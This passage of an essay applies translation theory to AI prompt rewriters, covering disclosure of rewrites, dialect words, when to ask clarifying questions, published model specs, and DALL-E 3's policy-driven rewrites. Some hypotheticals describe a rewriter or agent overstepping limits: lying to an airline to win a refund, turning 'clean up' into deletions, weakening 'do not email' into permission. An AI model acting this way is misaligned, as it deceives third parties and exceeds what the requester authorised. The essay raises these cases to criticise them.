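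The objection applies most obviously to a company that runs a rewriter for its own ends, but it also applies when nobody has such ends. Suppose a tenant wants to tell the landlord that "the boiler's bust again and I'm fed up". A rewriter may decide that the real purpose is to get the boiler fixed, that polite letters get quicker repairs, and that the anger can go. The definition of I offers some protection because it includes only what the requester would accept as what they asked for, which is a smaller set than everything that would do them good. A tenant who wanted to sound fed up can therefore say that the polite letter is outside it.

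That protection fails when the requester sees only part of what happened. Suppose a passenger asks an assistant to get a refund for a missed flight, and the rewriter instructs an agent to tell the airline, falsely, that the passenger was in hospital. The passenger is pleased to get the money, but might well have refused it had they known about the lie. Whether this outcome lies in I depends on whether "outcome" includes how the agent got the refund, and a test based on the requester's satisfaction will not distinguish a refund obtained by lying from one obtained honestly.

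### Loyalty instead of fidelity

Nord conceded that the purpose rule can easily be read as a license to use any means, which would let clients or translators manipulate the source as they liked. She thought this might be tolerable in a general theory, because such a theory need not apply directly to practice. But translators work in particular cultures, where readers already have beliefs about what a translation is. Some expect the author's exact opinion, while others expect the form of the original or simply a readable text. Readers who expect the author's exact opinion and unknowingly get a free adaptation will credit the author with things the author never wrote.

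In 1989 she therefore added a second principle, which she called loyalty. It is the responsibility translators have to the author, the client and the readers, all of whom "expect not to be betrayed in the process". She also includes translators' responsibility to themselves. Loyalty limits the purposes a translator may accept. A translation can have a different function from its source, but the new function must not contradict what the author was trying to do.

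Nord distinguishes loyalty from fidelity, which is a relation between two texts. A translator can achieve fidelity and still let everyone down. Her example is the Greek word *porneia* in Paul's letters, which covers prostitution, incest, adultery and several other things. Many Bibles use one word for it throughout, "fornication" in English and *Unzucht* in German. This is faithful to the surface of the Greek, but *Unzucht* is an obsolete legal term for practices that few readers would connect with themselves. A German reader can therefore agree with Paul, feel fine and change nothing, when Paul wanted people to change how they lived. On Nord's account, the faithful translation is disloyal to Paul because it defeats his appeal, and to readers because they think they are getting that appeal.

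The author, client and readers may want incompatible things, so loyalty cannot mean obeying them all. Nord instead asks translators to respect the author's intentions as far as they can find them out, anticipate where someone's expectations will clash with the translation, and explain themselves when they depart from those expectations. Nord's earlier article, *Scopos, Loyalty, and Translational Conventions*, describes the duty to explain as a responsibility not to deceive readers by breaking with convention without saying what one is doing and why.

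She also expects that, in return, authors who trust a translator to respect their intentions may consent to changes they would otherwise refuse, and clients who trust the translator may accept a text that differs from what they expected. This seems right for requests too. A person who has seen a rewriter leave their conditions alone has more reason to let it choose the keywords.

Loyalty is a real improvement as an answer to Pym, because the author and the readers now have claims on the translator that the client's fee cannot override. But it still relies heavily on the translator's judgment of what the author intended, and a dead author such as Paul cannot object. Requests are easier in this respect because the requester is usually reachable and about to look at the result. A provider can check whether its rewriter understood the requester by showing them the rewrite.

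### Square brackets and a preface

Nord has described how she tried to meet these duties. In 1999 she and her husband Klaus Berger, a New Testament scholar at Heidelberg, published a German translation of the New Testament and other early Christian writings. Its purpose was to make a foreign culture understandable without making it look like the readers' own.

The first chapter of the Letter of James calls believers the first fruits of God's creatures. The translators could not expect modern readers to know the idea behind this, that a new and better creation replaces the old one and begins with the birth of Jesus. So they added a word in brackets, "his [new] creation", which lets readers see the addition and read the sentence without it.

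The translators did not bracket everything they inserted. In the same five verses they added, without brackets, a remark that the whole process is like a twofold procreation, a statement that the same is true of the opposite, and a reference back to "this terrible sequence of events". Nord counts these as signposts that guide the reader "without being additions to the message". They may well be, but the translators decided where guidance ends and addition begins. A rewriter could similarly argue that including the Space Needle, and then the sunset, only makes explicit what "Seattle skyline" already implies.

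When a passage had two possible readings, the translators usually picked one because they believed lay readers were in no position to choose for themselves. Nord allows this only if the translator discloses and justifies the choice, for instance in a footnote. The book's preface, about twenty pages long, covers the method as a whole and warns readers that the translation departs from what they are used to in a Bible.

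In several passages, the translators had rendered *porneia* as the colloquial German word *Sex*, and a reviewer in the weekly *Die Zeit* called the modernization completely idiotic. Nord replied that the criticism was unjustified because the preface explained the strategy and the theory behind it. She argued that once translators have stated their purpose, critics can judge only whether the translation achieves it.

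This overstates what disclosure achieves. Explaining a choice gives readers a fair chance to disagree with it, and the reviewer may have read the preface and disagreed. It is also hard to reconcile with Nord's own principle. If loyalty limits which purposes are acceptable, critics must be free to call a stated purpose bad. Otherwise a provider could publish a sentence saying that it enriches prompts and be safe from any complaint about what the enrichment did.

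A better model is Nord's English translation of the theory itself, by Reiß and Vermeer. According to its preface, she was uncomfortable using masculine forms for all translators, but she knew from talking to both authors that they were skeptical of inclusive language. So she generally kept their masculine forms, avoided them where she could do so unobtrusively, and told the reader. When she replaced German examples with English ones, she marked the change in the text or in a note.

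### What a rewriter would owe

Nord calls loyalty "a moral principle guiding the relationships between human beings", so it is doubtful that a language model can owe it to anyone, but the company that builds and runs the rewriter can. An image model has no expectations to betray, but a freelance illustrator carrying out the request does, and should be able to tell which details the client asked for and which ones software added.

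Toward the requester, Nord's practice carries over quite directly. The rewriter would mark what it added:

Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline [at sunset], [with Mount Rainier in the distance]

It would give its reason, perhaps that the image model tends to do better with a described scene. The person illustrating a wet November morning could then delete two words and get a usable picture. But brackets show only additions, not deletions. When "good restaurants near me" becomes "top restaurants San Francisco", the new query doesn't show that "near me" was removed. To catch that, the requester has to see the original and the rewrite side by side, with a reason for what is missing.

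Some products already show their rewrites, including Anthropic's prompt improver and, for short prompts, Veo's rewriter. But people may not read them. Nord's readers had one preface for a whole book, but a requester would get 86 words of explanation for a six-word request, and again for the next picture. An agent that runs thirty searches would produce thirty rewritten queries, and checking them all would take more time than the rewriter saves. One remedy is to show only the changes that fail the omission or addition check, which the equivalence view uses to reject rewrites. An added sunset or a dropped "near me" would then be shown, but a reordered sentence would not, because it passes both checks.

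Disclosure has some value even if few people look at it. Reiß and Vermeer count an action as provisionally successful for as long as nobody protests, but say that nobody can decide whether it succeeded if no reaction can reach the person who acted. A hidden rewrite comes close to that situation. The requester who gets an unwanted sunset can complain about the picture, but will probably blame the image model or their own six words. The user on the OpenAI forum who disliked the added complexity could object to the rewriting only after discovering it. If one requester in a hundred reads the marked version and protests, the provider learns something it could not have learned from the satisfied silence of the other ninety-nine.

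Telling the requester about a rewrite doesn't help if the notice comes too late. If the executor's action is hard to undo, as when the AI has changed "clean up" to "delete unneeded files", the requester has to see the new wording before the executor does.

A harder problem arises when the executor needs something that the requester would not expect. Suppose an image model tends to draw whatever a prompt mentions, so that "a beach with no umbrellas" produces umbrellas. The rewriter deletes "with no umbrellas". Judged by the text alone, this clearly widens the request, because the new version allows umbrellas. But it also makes a beach without umbrellas more likely, which is what the requester wanted, so the deletion is acceptable under the purpose view. A requester who saw it without explanation would still think that the rewriter had ignored the only condition they stated.

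Loyalty handles this case fairly well. The executor gets the version that works, and the requester gets a version with the deletion marked and a sentence explaining it. The rewriter also keeps the condition on record so that someone or something can check the finished picture for umbrellas. This check matters because the deleted words were still part of the request, and the executor no longer sees them.

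## Third view: the rewrite must keep what is particular to the requester

A rewriter can keep every condition in a request, lead to a result the requester likes, and still replace unusual wording with the usual wording. Under the first two views, this hardly counts as a fault. Some translation theorists consider it both the worst and the most common fault in translation.

### Moving the reader or moving the author

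The argument goes back to a lecture that the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher gave at the Royal Academy of Science in Berlin on June 24, 1813. Pym (1995) notes in *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge* that many later theories have echoed the lecture's central claim.

Schleiermacher claimed in *On the Different Methods of Translating* that a translator has only two options. The translator can leave the author alone as far as possible and move the reader, so that a German reading Tacitus in translation keeps noticing that Tacitus was a Roman. Or the translator can leave the reader alone and move the author, so that Tacitus writes as he would have written had he been a German. Schleiermacher thought that anyone who mixed the two methods would probably fail to bring author and reader together at all.

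He preferred to move the reader toward the author. He argued that people form their thoughts in the language they grew up with, and that the best writers also change that language. Nobody can separate Tacitus's thoughts from his Latin and work out what they would have been in German.

With requests, the requester is the author and the executor is the reader. Most rewriters move the author toward the reader by producing what the requester might have typed if they were good at writing prompts. Schleiermacher's objection has some force here. Someone able to describe a watercolor in 86 words would have decided on the light and the viewpoint. The person who typed six words may never have made those decisions, in which case the rewriter has to invent them. But many requests do not depend on their wording in this way. A person who wants a file renamed wants the same thing however they phrase it.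 Schleiermacher made a similar allowance for business dealings, where plain objects and facts determine what the words have to express.

He also observed that people translate within their own language. When someone of another temperament speaks, we privately put their words our own way, because the same words would carry a different weight coming from us. He left this out of his theory because he thought it too fleeting for rules, but it is close to what an AI rewriter does with every request.

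### The translator nobody notices

The American translator and theorist Lawrence Venuti used Schleiermacher's distinction to attack the way publishers and reviewers judge translations. In *Genealogies of Translation Theory*, Venuti (1991) argued that they praise a translation when it reads so fluently that it could pass for an original. Translators achieve this fluency through current usage, simple syntax and words with one clear meaning. The more fluent the translation, the less readers suspect that anyone made those choices, an effect Venuti called the translator's invisibility. Domestication means fitting a foreign text to the receiving culture's habits, and foreignization means keeping its strangeness visible.

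Venuti did not think a translator could present foreignness in pure form. What strikes readers as strange depends on what they are used to. For example, an English version of Schleiermacher's lecture has the phrase "bent toward a foreign likeness". The word order "toward a foreign likeness bent" would be nearer the German, but English readers would find it archaic. Venuti also thought that Schleiermacher's taste for the foreign belonged to a small educated class with nationalist ambitions, which is a reason not to treat strangeness as good in itself.

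A Singaporean who asks for a picture of "a sotong on a counter" is using the ordinary local word for squid. The word is unusual only relative to training data written mostly in other varieties of English. So what is particular to a requester includes any wording a rewriter would not predict, whether the requester chose it deliberately or used it out of habit.

Venuti's complaint about invisibility applies in part to AI rewrites. A fluent rewrite conceals what it replaced, since it gives the requester little reason to wonder about the original wording. Venuti's other concern, that invisibility deprives human translators of money and recognition, does not apply to a language model because it has no career.

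### Three of Berman's twelve tendencies

Antoine Berman (1985), who translated Latin American fiction into French, tried to specify what fluent translators do to a text by listing twelve "deforming tendencies". His essay appears in *The Translation Studies Reader* (Venuti, 2012). He thought the tendencies were largely unconscious, and that translators could not escape them just by knowing about them. The tendencies of clarification, expansion and ennoblement are all present in the Seattle rewrite that Microsoft published.

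Clarification specifies what the original leaves indefinite. The Argentine novelist Roberto Arlt wrote of "the excessiveness of hope", and a French translator feels obliged to say what there was an excess of. Similarly, the Seattle request doesn't specify the light, and the rewrite adds a setting sun.

Expansion, in Berman's sense, makes a text longer without adding meaning. A painter would learn almost nothing from the rewrite's sentence openings "The painting illustrates" and "Imagine", or from its closing claim that light and shadow will add "depth and dynamism".

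Ennoblement means using the original as raw material for elegant sentences. The requester wrote "skyline", and the rewrite uses that word once, then switches to "sprawling cityscape" and "multihued urban panorama".

The two equivalence checks detect only one of these changes, the sunset. But the empty phrases and grand synonyms may well lead an image model to produce a glossier image than the six plain words would.

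The complaint in *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission* began with a similar request, for an "acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees". The rewrite made the painting "intricately detailed", the sunflower "towering" and the bees earnest in their search for nectar. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image model, describes prompt rewriters as common practice but criticizes many of them for adding redundant or invented details that drift from what the user intended.

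Berman also warned about exoticization, in which a translator exaggerates local color to fit a stereotype so that the text will seem more authentic. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found a very similar effect, with prompt revision introducing lederhosen, fondue and watchtowers. Leaving prompts unrevised does not fully solve the problem, because the image models still produced bindis, dhotis and curry for India.

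Readers rarely notice any of this. Berman remarked that anyone can see when a translator has massacred a poem by Hölderlin, but that the damage to a novel by Kafka or Faulkner is harder to see, especially if the translation seems good. In one French translation of Faulkner, a passage with four punctuation marks came out with twenty-two, eighteen of them commas. A French reader who didn't have the English text would have found the passage well punctuated.

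### What the common word replaces

Applied to requests, the third view is that a rewriter should not replace an odd, regional, blunt or expert choice with the common one just because the common one is smoother. In October 2023, Willison asked ChatGPT for "a super posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco F1". ChatGPT changed "super posh" to "refined" in one of the prompts it passed to DALL-E 3, to "sophisticated" in another, and to "posh" in a third. The word "refined" turns a joke at the pelican's expense into a compliment. The pictures may have been just as good, since a pelican with a monocle is funny anyway.

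The choice of word matters more in this invented example. A woman in Aberdeen types, "Write a short speech for my dad's 80th. He's thrawn and we'd not have him any other way." "Thrawn" is a Scots word for someone stubborn and contrary, often to their own disadvantage. The rewriter changes her message into a request for a short, warm speech that celebrates a stubborn father and his family's love for him, and the next model writes it. The speech is good, the guests laugh, and the daughter is pleased. But it would suit any stubborn father, and it leaves out the word his family has used about him for forty years.

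The rewrite nearly passes the equivalence checks, because a dictionary would define "thrawn" as "stubborn". It also succeeds on the purpose view, because the daughter accepts the speech as what she asked for. A defender of that view could reply that keeping "thrawn" would have served her purpose better. That is probably true, but a generic speech can also fall inside the intended set.

One way to look for this kind of loss is to compare the request with a more ordinary one. Let C be the request most people would have typed for the same purpose, here perhaps one with "stubborn" in it. Then check whether the rewriter turns both into the same text:

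rewriter(R) = rewriter(C), although R ≠ C

If it does, the rewrite has lost whatever distinguished R from C. The loss may be harmless, such as when R differs from C only by a spelling mistake. Someone still has to judge whether the difference mattered, and if the rewriter works partly at random, it would have to be run several times on both R and C.

### Strangeness on purpose

Nord and Berger coined the word *Vorhochzeit*, "pre-wedding", for their German translation of the New Testament. In Mark's Gospel, people ask Jesus why his disciples are not fasting, and he asks in reply whether wedding guests can fast while the bridegroom is with them. Many translations make this sound like the wedding day, but Nord and Berger took it to be an earlier time, when the bridegroom celebrates with his male friends. They modelled the word on *Vorweihnachtszeit*, the period before Christmas. Nord explains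 that they chose an unusual word to stop readers from quickly equating the custom with one of their own.

Here the strangeness served the translation's declared purpose of making a foreign culture understandable. Nord therefore treats "exoticizing" translation as one of several functions a translator may choose. She uses the word to mean a focus on what is foreign in the content, and doesn't imply stereotype as Berman does. On her account, the third view is only one possible skopos, and a rewriter should keep what is particular when the purpose calls for it.

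Berman would not have accepted this, because he held that receiving the foreign as foreign was the ethical aim of all translation. For requests, Nord's position is more convincing, because nobody owes that kind of respect to a request such as a search for a plumber.

But the third view still corrects the second on one point, because unusual words are often the best evidence of what a particular requester wants. A speechwriter learns more from "thrawn" than from the rest of the Aberdeen request. Without a brief, a rewriter may dismiss such words, since the easiest purpose to infer is the one most people have when they type something similar, and the words seem irrelevant to that purpose. A rewriter that works from purpose therefore has to account for them before deciding what the purpose is.

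### Four objections

Berman analyzed only novels and essays, and Venuti was writing about the power of English- and French-language publishing over other cultures. Rhythm and sound matter very little in a request like "good restaurants near me". The concern about power is more relevant, because a single company's rewriter may handle requests from millions of people, and those whose English is furthest from the model's norm have the most to lose if it pulls their wording toward its own usual phrasing.

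A more practical objection is that the executor may not understand the unusual word. Zhou, An and colleagues (2025), in *DialectGen*, tested this on 17 image and video models. They wrote prompts in standard American English, replaced one word with a synonym from another variety of English, and had speakers of that variety confirm that the meaning was the same. A single such word often spoiled the picture. Flux, an image model, could not draw a "brinjal", the Indian English word for an eggplant.

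The team ran DALL-E 3 with and without prompt rewriting. The figures show how much an automatic score of how well the image matched the prompt fell when short prompts used the dialect word.

| Variety of English | Drop without rewriting | Drop with rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Chicano | 42.0% | 26.9% |
| Indian | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| Singaporean | 25.6% | 12.7% |
| African American | 19.0% | 22.1% |
| British | 3.6% | 6.5% |

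Rewriting helped most with the varieties the model had handled worst, and slightly increased the drop for the two it had handled best. This is good evidence that executors sometimes need the conventional word, at least among models from 2025 and earlier. It is weaker evidence about words like "thrawn", because the team left out culturally unique words with no standard equivalent and scored every picture against the standard prompt. The test therefore covers only cases where swapping the word loses no meaning.

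Zhou and colleagues also tried to repair an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which averaged 57.8 on dialect prompts. Having GPT-5 translate the prompts into standard American English raised the score to 64.6. Training the part of the model that processes the prompt to recognize the dialect words raised it to 77.7, almost level with the 77.9 it scored on standard prompts. Retraining the model, which in Schleiermacher's terms moves the reader toward the author, worked much better than translating the prompts. However, only someone who can retrain the executor has that option.

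Many requesters also want polish. Suppose someone types "flyer for jumble sale sat 10am, cheap n cheerful pls". They surely want "Saturday" spelled out. But "cheap n cheerful" describes how the flyer should look, and a rewriter that changes it to "an elegant, professionally designed flyer" removes the only design instruction in the request. Requesters usually want the result polished, and a rewriter can tidy the spelling without making the style fancier. Rewriting is also safer where the requester made no choice. *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports substantial gains on requests such as "add a title", which give neither the words nor the style.

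Finally, strangeness can be accidental. Newmark (1991) pointed out that a close translation may make readers laugh or feel embarrassed when the author didn't intend it. People make slips when they type requests on phones, dictate them, or write them in a third language, and a rewriter that preserved every slip would embarrass them too. There is no general way to tell a slip from a choice, though a word that recurs, or that belongs to a trade or a region, is more likely to be a choice. Removing a choice tends to be harder to notice than preserving a slip, because the result still reads well.

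### Instructions that nobody reads as prose

Much of what Berman wanted to protect has no place in a prompt for a sub-agent, which nobody reads for pleasure. Word choice still matters there when a more common word would mean something else. Suppose a potter asks an agent to find bowls with a "crawled" glaze, one that has pulled back in the kiln and left patches of bare clay. Most people consider this a defect. If a rewriter substitutes the more familiar "crackle glaze," the agent will find bowls covered in fine cracks instead. Few people write "crawled glaze" out of habit, so the term's rarity is a reason to keep it.

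Rewriting blunt wording requires the same caution. Changing "Do not email the client" to "avoid emailing the client where possible" makes the instruction more courteous, but it also gives an agent permission to send the email.

A rewriter can often keep the unusual word and explain it, as in "crawled glaze (pulled back to show bare clay; not crackle)". Schleiermacher thought this sort of paraphrase wavered between "too much" and "too little" and lost the living speech of the original. That loss is serious in a translation of Plato, but an instruction to a sub-agent has no such quality to preserve. The dialect experiments offer some indirect support for explaining, because every model lost less on longer prompts, which gave more context for the unfamiliar word. In human ratings, DALL-E 3 without rewriting dropped by about 27% on the shorter prompts and 12% on the longer ones.

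A search box is harder, because the extra words can make the results less relevant. The rewriter can search for the potter's own term first and try a more common one only if the first search returns few results.

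## Should the rewriter fill a gap, leave it open or ask?

Requests leave out far more than they contain. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for a photorealistic image of a robot relaxing under a tree. The prompt doesn't specify the kind of tree, the season, the robot's size, or whether the robot is alone.

Researchers call a request underspecified when it lacks details that a good response depends on. *Overcoming RLHF* (2024) found that more than 23% of 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public dataset, were severely underspecified. Missing information is clearly not rare, although the exact share depends on where one draws the line for "severely", and people may write to chatbots differently now.

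Many gaps are harmless. If the requester would be happy with an oak, a palm or a willow, choosing any of these trees cannot take the picture outside the intended set, I. A gap matters when W(R) contains both outcomes the requester would accept and outcomes they would reject, and the missing detail determines which kind they get.

The three views differ on such gaps. Under the equivalence view, the rewriter should leave the tree unspecified, because "oak" rules out palms and so fails the addition check. Under the purpose view, the rewriter may write "oak" if that makes an acceptable picture more likely. According to the third view, the rewriter will probably pick the tree most people get, which is a poor guess for anyone who wanted something else. All three views permit asking, but a question takes up the requester's time, and many rewriters have no way to ask one.

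### Leaving a gap open

When the rewriter leaves a gap open, the executor usually fills it. Suppose the rewriter passes on the robot prompt unchanged, so that W(R′) = W(R). The image model still has to draw a particular tree, so it narrows the request to a single picture using defaults from its own training. In the study of cultural bias in prompt revision, image models given unrevised prompts about India added bindis and dhotis on their own.

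So a strict rewriter doesn't protect the requester from unwanted guesses, only from the rewriter's guesses. Whether that helps depends on which component knows more. Let p(rewriter) be the chance that the rewriter's choice would be wrong for this requester, and p(executor) the chance that the executor's default would be. On the purpose view, filling the gap makes sense when

p(rewriter) < p(executor)

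A rewriter may have access to a whole conversation that places the robot in a story set in Kerala, while the image model receives only one sentence. In that case the rewriter should mention a coconut palm. Microsoft's system was working from only six words when it put a sunset behind Seattle, so there was no particular reason to expect its choice of light to suit the requester better than the image model's.

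Some executors can leave a gap open in what they produce. A research report on surfboards can cover both short and long boards and let the reader choose. A single picture can't show both noon and sunset, and an agent that books a hotel has to pick one. An image generator can offer some choice by making four pictures, but if the rewritten prompt specifies a sunset, all four will probably show one.

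OpenAI follows the leave-it-open approach in its published instructions for developers who want a model to rewrite a question before a deep research run. The rewriter must include every detail the user gave and describe any missing essential detail as open-ended. OpenAI adds, "If the user has not provided a particular detail, do not invent one." These rules are close to the equivalence view, since keeping every detail corresponds to the omission check and the ban on invention to the addition check. They also suit the task, because a report can compare alternatives.

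But describing a point as open can add a claim that the requester didn't make. OpenAI's sample request begins "Research surfboards for me." Suppose the person has $400 to spend and didn't think to mention it. A rewriter that follows the instructions might write "I am flexible on price," which is false. The new version allows the same reports as the original, so it passes both checks, but it gives a research model less reason to look for cheap boards. "I have not given a budget" would be accurate and hardly longer.

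OpenAI also tells the rewriter to write in the first person, as if it were the user. This causes trouble because the same instructions tell it to add requests for tables where they would help, specify the report's format and, for product research, prefer official sites and established shops such as Amazon to aggregators and blogs written to attract search traffic. These additions may well improve the report, and the purpose view would allow them, but in the first person they look like the surfer's own conditions. If the best information on used boards is on a blog, nothing in the rewritten request shows that the surfer never objected to blogs. Putting the additions in brackets like those in Nord and Berger's New Testament would easily solve this.

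ChatGPT asks the user clarifying questions before this rewriting. OpenAI's sample prompt for those questions tells the model to gather all the information the task needs, concisely, without asking for anything unnecessary or already provided. The rewriter then leaves open whatever the user's answers didn't settle.

### The letter and the spirit

Rules for assistants in general give them more room to guess. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, covers models that deal directly with users, who also leave out details. OpenAI asks the model to consider an instruction's underlying intent and context as well as its literal wording. If the intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works on several readings or make a safe guess, and it should state its assumptions and ask questions "as appropriate". When acting as an agent, the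 model should be more cautious and try to minimize irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

This is largely the purpose view, with a limit that resembles Nord's loyalty. A model may look past the wording to the user's long-term goals, but it may not pursue those goals in ways the instructions don't state or logically require. In OpenAI's example, a user is having difficulty with a colleague. The model can suggest how to approach the colleague but must never message them on its own initiative.

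OpenAI has the model avoid trivial questions by assuming that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". This is a sensible default, but it is also what the third view objects to. The average person who wants a speech for a father's eightieth birthday does not want "thrawn" in it. OpenAI says the assumption must not override explicit or implicit instructions, so a model that notices the odd word should give it more weight than the average person's preferences, though noticing it is difficult.

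OpenAI has since reorganized the document's guidance around five values, one of which is faithfulness to human intent, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with an earlier one and quotes a passage that warns against two opposite errors: following instructions only literally, and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. OpenAI's example is a person who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it must not treat its prediction that the person will change their mind as a decision they have already made.

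In the case of the tenant with the broken boiler, a rewriter that took out the anger because the tenant would be glad of it next week would break this rule, however good its prediction. The recommended alternative is to raise the matter with the tenant, but a hidden rewriter usually can't do that, so it should leave the anger in.

The new version also has several pages on using what the model knows about a user. As Mowshowitz summarizes them, the model should adjust to context and history without generalizing too far or overriding the details of the request. A model that knows the user is vegan could add "vegan" to a search for dinner nearby, but not to a search for a steakhouse. This is the closest of OpenAI's rules to the third view, because it replaces the average person with the particular user. It gives no guidance on the parents who eat meat if the user never mentions them.

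In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret what people want "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Substantive edits would be too liberal for someone who asks for help with an essay's flow, since they probably don't want its content changed. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's reliance on character and virtue. On missing details, though, both companies take much the same position, close to Nord's, that the model should serve the requester's purpose without substituting another.

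The essay example also fits the third view, though for a different reason. A writer who asks only about flow has made choices about everything else, and those choices belong to the writer. The edits would also fail under the equivalence view, for the simpler reason that the request never mentioned content.

### When a question is worth asking

"As appropriate" doesn't settle when to ask. A simple rule compares the expected cost of a wrong guess with the cost of a question. Let p be the chance that the guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. Guessing then costs p × L on average, and asking costs c, so the rewriter should

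ask when p × L > c

The numbers below are invented, but they are roughly the right size for the two tasks.

| Task | p | L | p × L | c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A research run that may cover the wrong kind of surfboard | 0.3 | 20 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 minute | ask |
| A picture that may have the wrong light | 0.5 | 0.5 minutes | 0.25 minutes | 1 minute | guess |

Only the research run justifies a question, even though the guess about the picture is more likely to be wrong. Dividing both sides by L gives c / L, the chance of error above which asking is worthwhile. For the research run, this is 1/20, or 5%. For the picture it is 2, which no probability can reach, so asking would be worse than even a guess that was certain to fail. Consistent with this, ChatGPT asks before a long research run, while image generators usually draw without asking.

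The estimate of half a minute for a new picture holds only if the requester can say "no sunset" and get a picture without one. The user on the OpenAI forum who wanted simpler images had more trouble, because the rewriter kept adding complexity. Wrong guesses take longer to fix when the rewrite is hidden. If a requester spends ten minutes struggling with a rewriter they don't know about, p × L rises to 5 minutes and the question is worth asking.

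Small risks also add up. Suppose a rewriter fills ten gaps and each choice has a 90% chance of suiting the requester. If the choices are independent, the chance that all ten suit is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Asking ten questions would be no better, because most people would give up before the end. *Overcoming RLHF* gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether their outfit is appropriate for an event that night. The chatbot could just answer yes, or it could hedge with a list of factors such as dress code and fabric. It could question the user about their height, trousers and favorite color, or it could ask only what they are wearing and what the dress code is. The answer depends mostly on those last two details, so asking about them gets most of the benefit for a small part of the effort.

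Another way to interrupt the user less is to guess all the missing details and then ask once for approval. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells the assistant to book a business trip from San Francisco to London for March 15 to 18, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and to "go ahead and book everything". In the recommended reply, the assistant gives a short list of its assumptions and asks for approval before booking. It assumes that the user will arrive on March 15, prefers a non-stop flight and has a total budget of $4,000, though the user never mentioned a budget.

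That list is a rewritten request, shown to the user before anyone acts on it. If each of those three guesses has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 27%. If an error means an hour of rebooking, the expected loss is about 16 minutes, while reading the list takes perhaps a minute. So the question is worth asking even though the user said to go ahead. The user still has to read the list carefully. Flights from San Francisco usually land in London the next day, so arriving on the 15th means leaving on the 14th, and a user who planned to leave on the 15th could easily miss that.

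The same trade-off appears in research on how people talk to each other. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that people decide whether to act or ask first by weighing their uncertainty about what someone needs against the cost of the available actions. Its first experiment varied the uncertainty, the costs and the number of options, and recorded which response participants chose. The study then fitted a computational model to those choices. This is a useful way to test whether a rule like p × L > c describes ordinary conversation. Unlike a rewriter, though, a person in a conversation can nearly always ask, and can often see from the other's face that a guess was wrong.

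### What the rule assumes

The rule takes for granted that the requester knows the answer. A beginner can say whether they have surfed before but may have no idea what volume of board they need. Let q be the chance that the question gets a usable answer. If it doesn't, the rewriter has spent c and must guess anyway, so asking costs c + (1 − q) × p × L. Comparing this with p × L gives a corrected rule:

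ask when q × p × L > c

For the surfboard research, p × L was 6 minutes. A question about experience, with q near 1, saves nearly all of that on average, so it is still worth a minute. A question about volume, with q at 0.1, saves only 0.6 minutes on average, so it isn't worth a minute. If the requester will recognize the right picture only when they see it, q is low for almost every question, and a quick draft will help them more than a series of questions.

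The rewriter also needs an estimate of p, but a rough one will do. In the research example, asking is worthwhile at any p above 5%, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 10% or 40%. The damaging mistake is overconfidence. A rewriter that put p at 2% would calculate an expected loss of 0.4 minutes and never ask.

Even a correct p doesn't show which users lose time. Suppose 95% of users want the same thing, a wrong guess wastes 10 minutes and a question takes one. Guessing loses half a minute on average, so under the rule the rewriter should guess for everyone. But the other 5% may be the same people each time, and they lose 10 minutes on every request. For them p is 1, and the rewriter can't find this out if it always assumes they want what the average person wants. Remembering a correction would help, since a minute spent on one question could then save time on all their later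 requests.

Finally, measuring L in minutes assumes that someone can undo the mistake. That holds for a wrong report, which wastes time, but not for deleting the only copy of a family photograph. When a mistake can't be undone, changing the action often works better than refining the estimate. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete six months of old promotional email. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. Archiving doesn't change p, but it makes L much smaller.

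Replacing "delete" with "archive" changes the user's request, so the model proposes the change and waits. If a rewriter made the change without telling the user, they might later wonder why their mailbox was still full. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version moved the rule on controlling side effects down to a level that users can explicitly override, which may change little in practice. Either way, a user who has said "delete them permanently and don't check with me" has already answered the model's question.

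When a request looks mistaken, OpenAI tells the model to lean toward asking before it takes a potentially costly action. Its examples include a forgotten "not" and contradictory details, which would cover the hotel booking for a Tuesday whose date falls on a Wednesday. With two plausible dates, p is about one half, and spending a minute on a question is less trouble than booking a room for the wrong night.

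How disruptive a question is also varies. Questions interrupt less before work has started, which is one reason to ask early in a conversation, as Sarkar and colleagues advise. If someone has left an agent running and gone to lunch, a question stops the work until they come back. Each question also affects how the requester answers the next one. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything automatically. A question then still takes up the requester's time, but q is close to zero, and the requester approves the wrong hotel as readily as the right one.

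## Whose purpose counts when the provider has aims of its own

A rewriter may interpret a request correctly and still change it because the company that runs it has other aims, such as obeying the law, protecting the people shown in a picture, representing groups fairly or avoiding bad publicity. Some of these aims benefit the public and some mainly benefit the company, but none is the requester's purpose unless the requester shares it.

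### DALL·E 3 in October 2023

The version of DALL·E 3 built into ChatGPT is an unusually well-documented case. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, the language model GPT-4 talked to the user and then wrote the prompt for the image model. If the request was vague, GPT-4 added "interesting details" to make the picture more compelling.

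The same step also enforced OpenAI's rules. It removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and specified what people looked like. OpenAI had found in an early trial that DALL·E 3's pictures of people mostly showed young white women, so it tuned ChatGPT to describe a wider range of people when the user had not said who should appear.

OpenAI published three examples of how the rewriter removed names, all from prompts written for testing.

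| In the request | In the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, playing the ukulele | a political leader on the same beach, with the same ukulele |
| LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby | a professional basketball player as a jockey |
| Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit | a well-respected elderly black politician in the suit |

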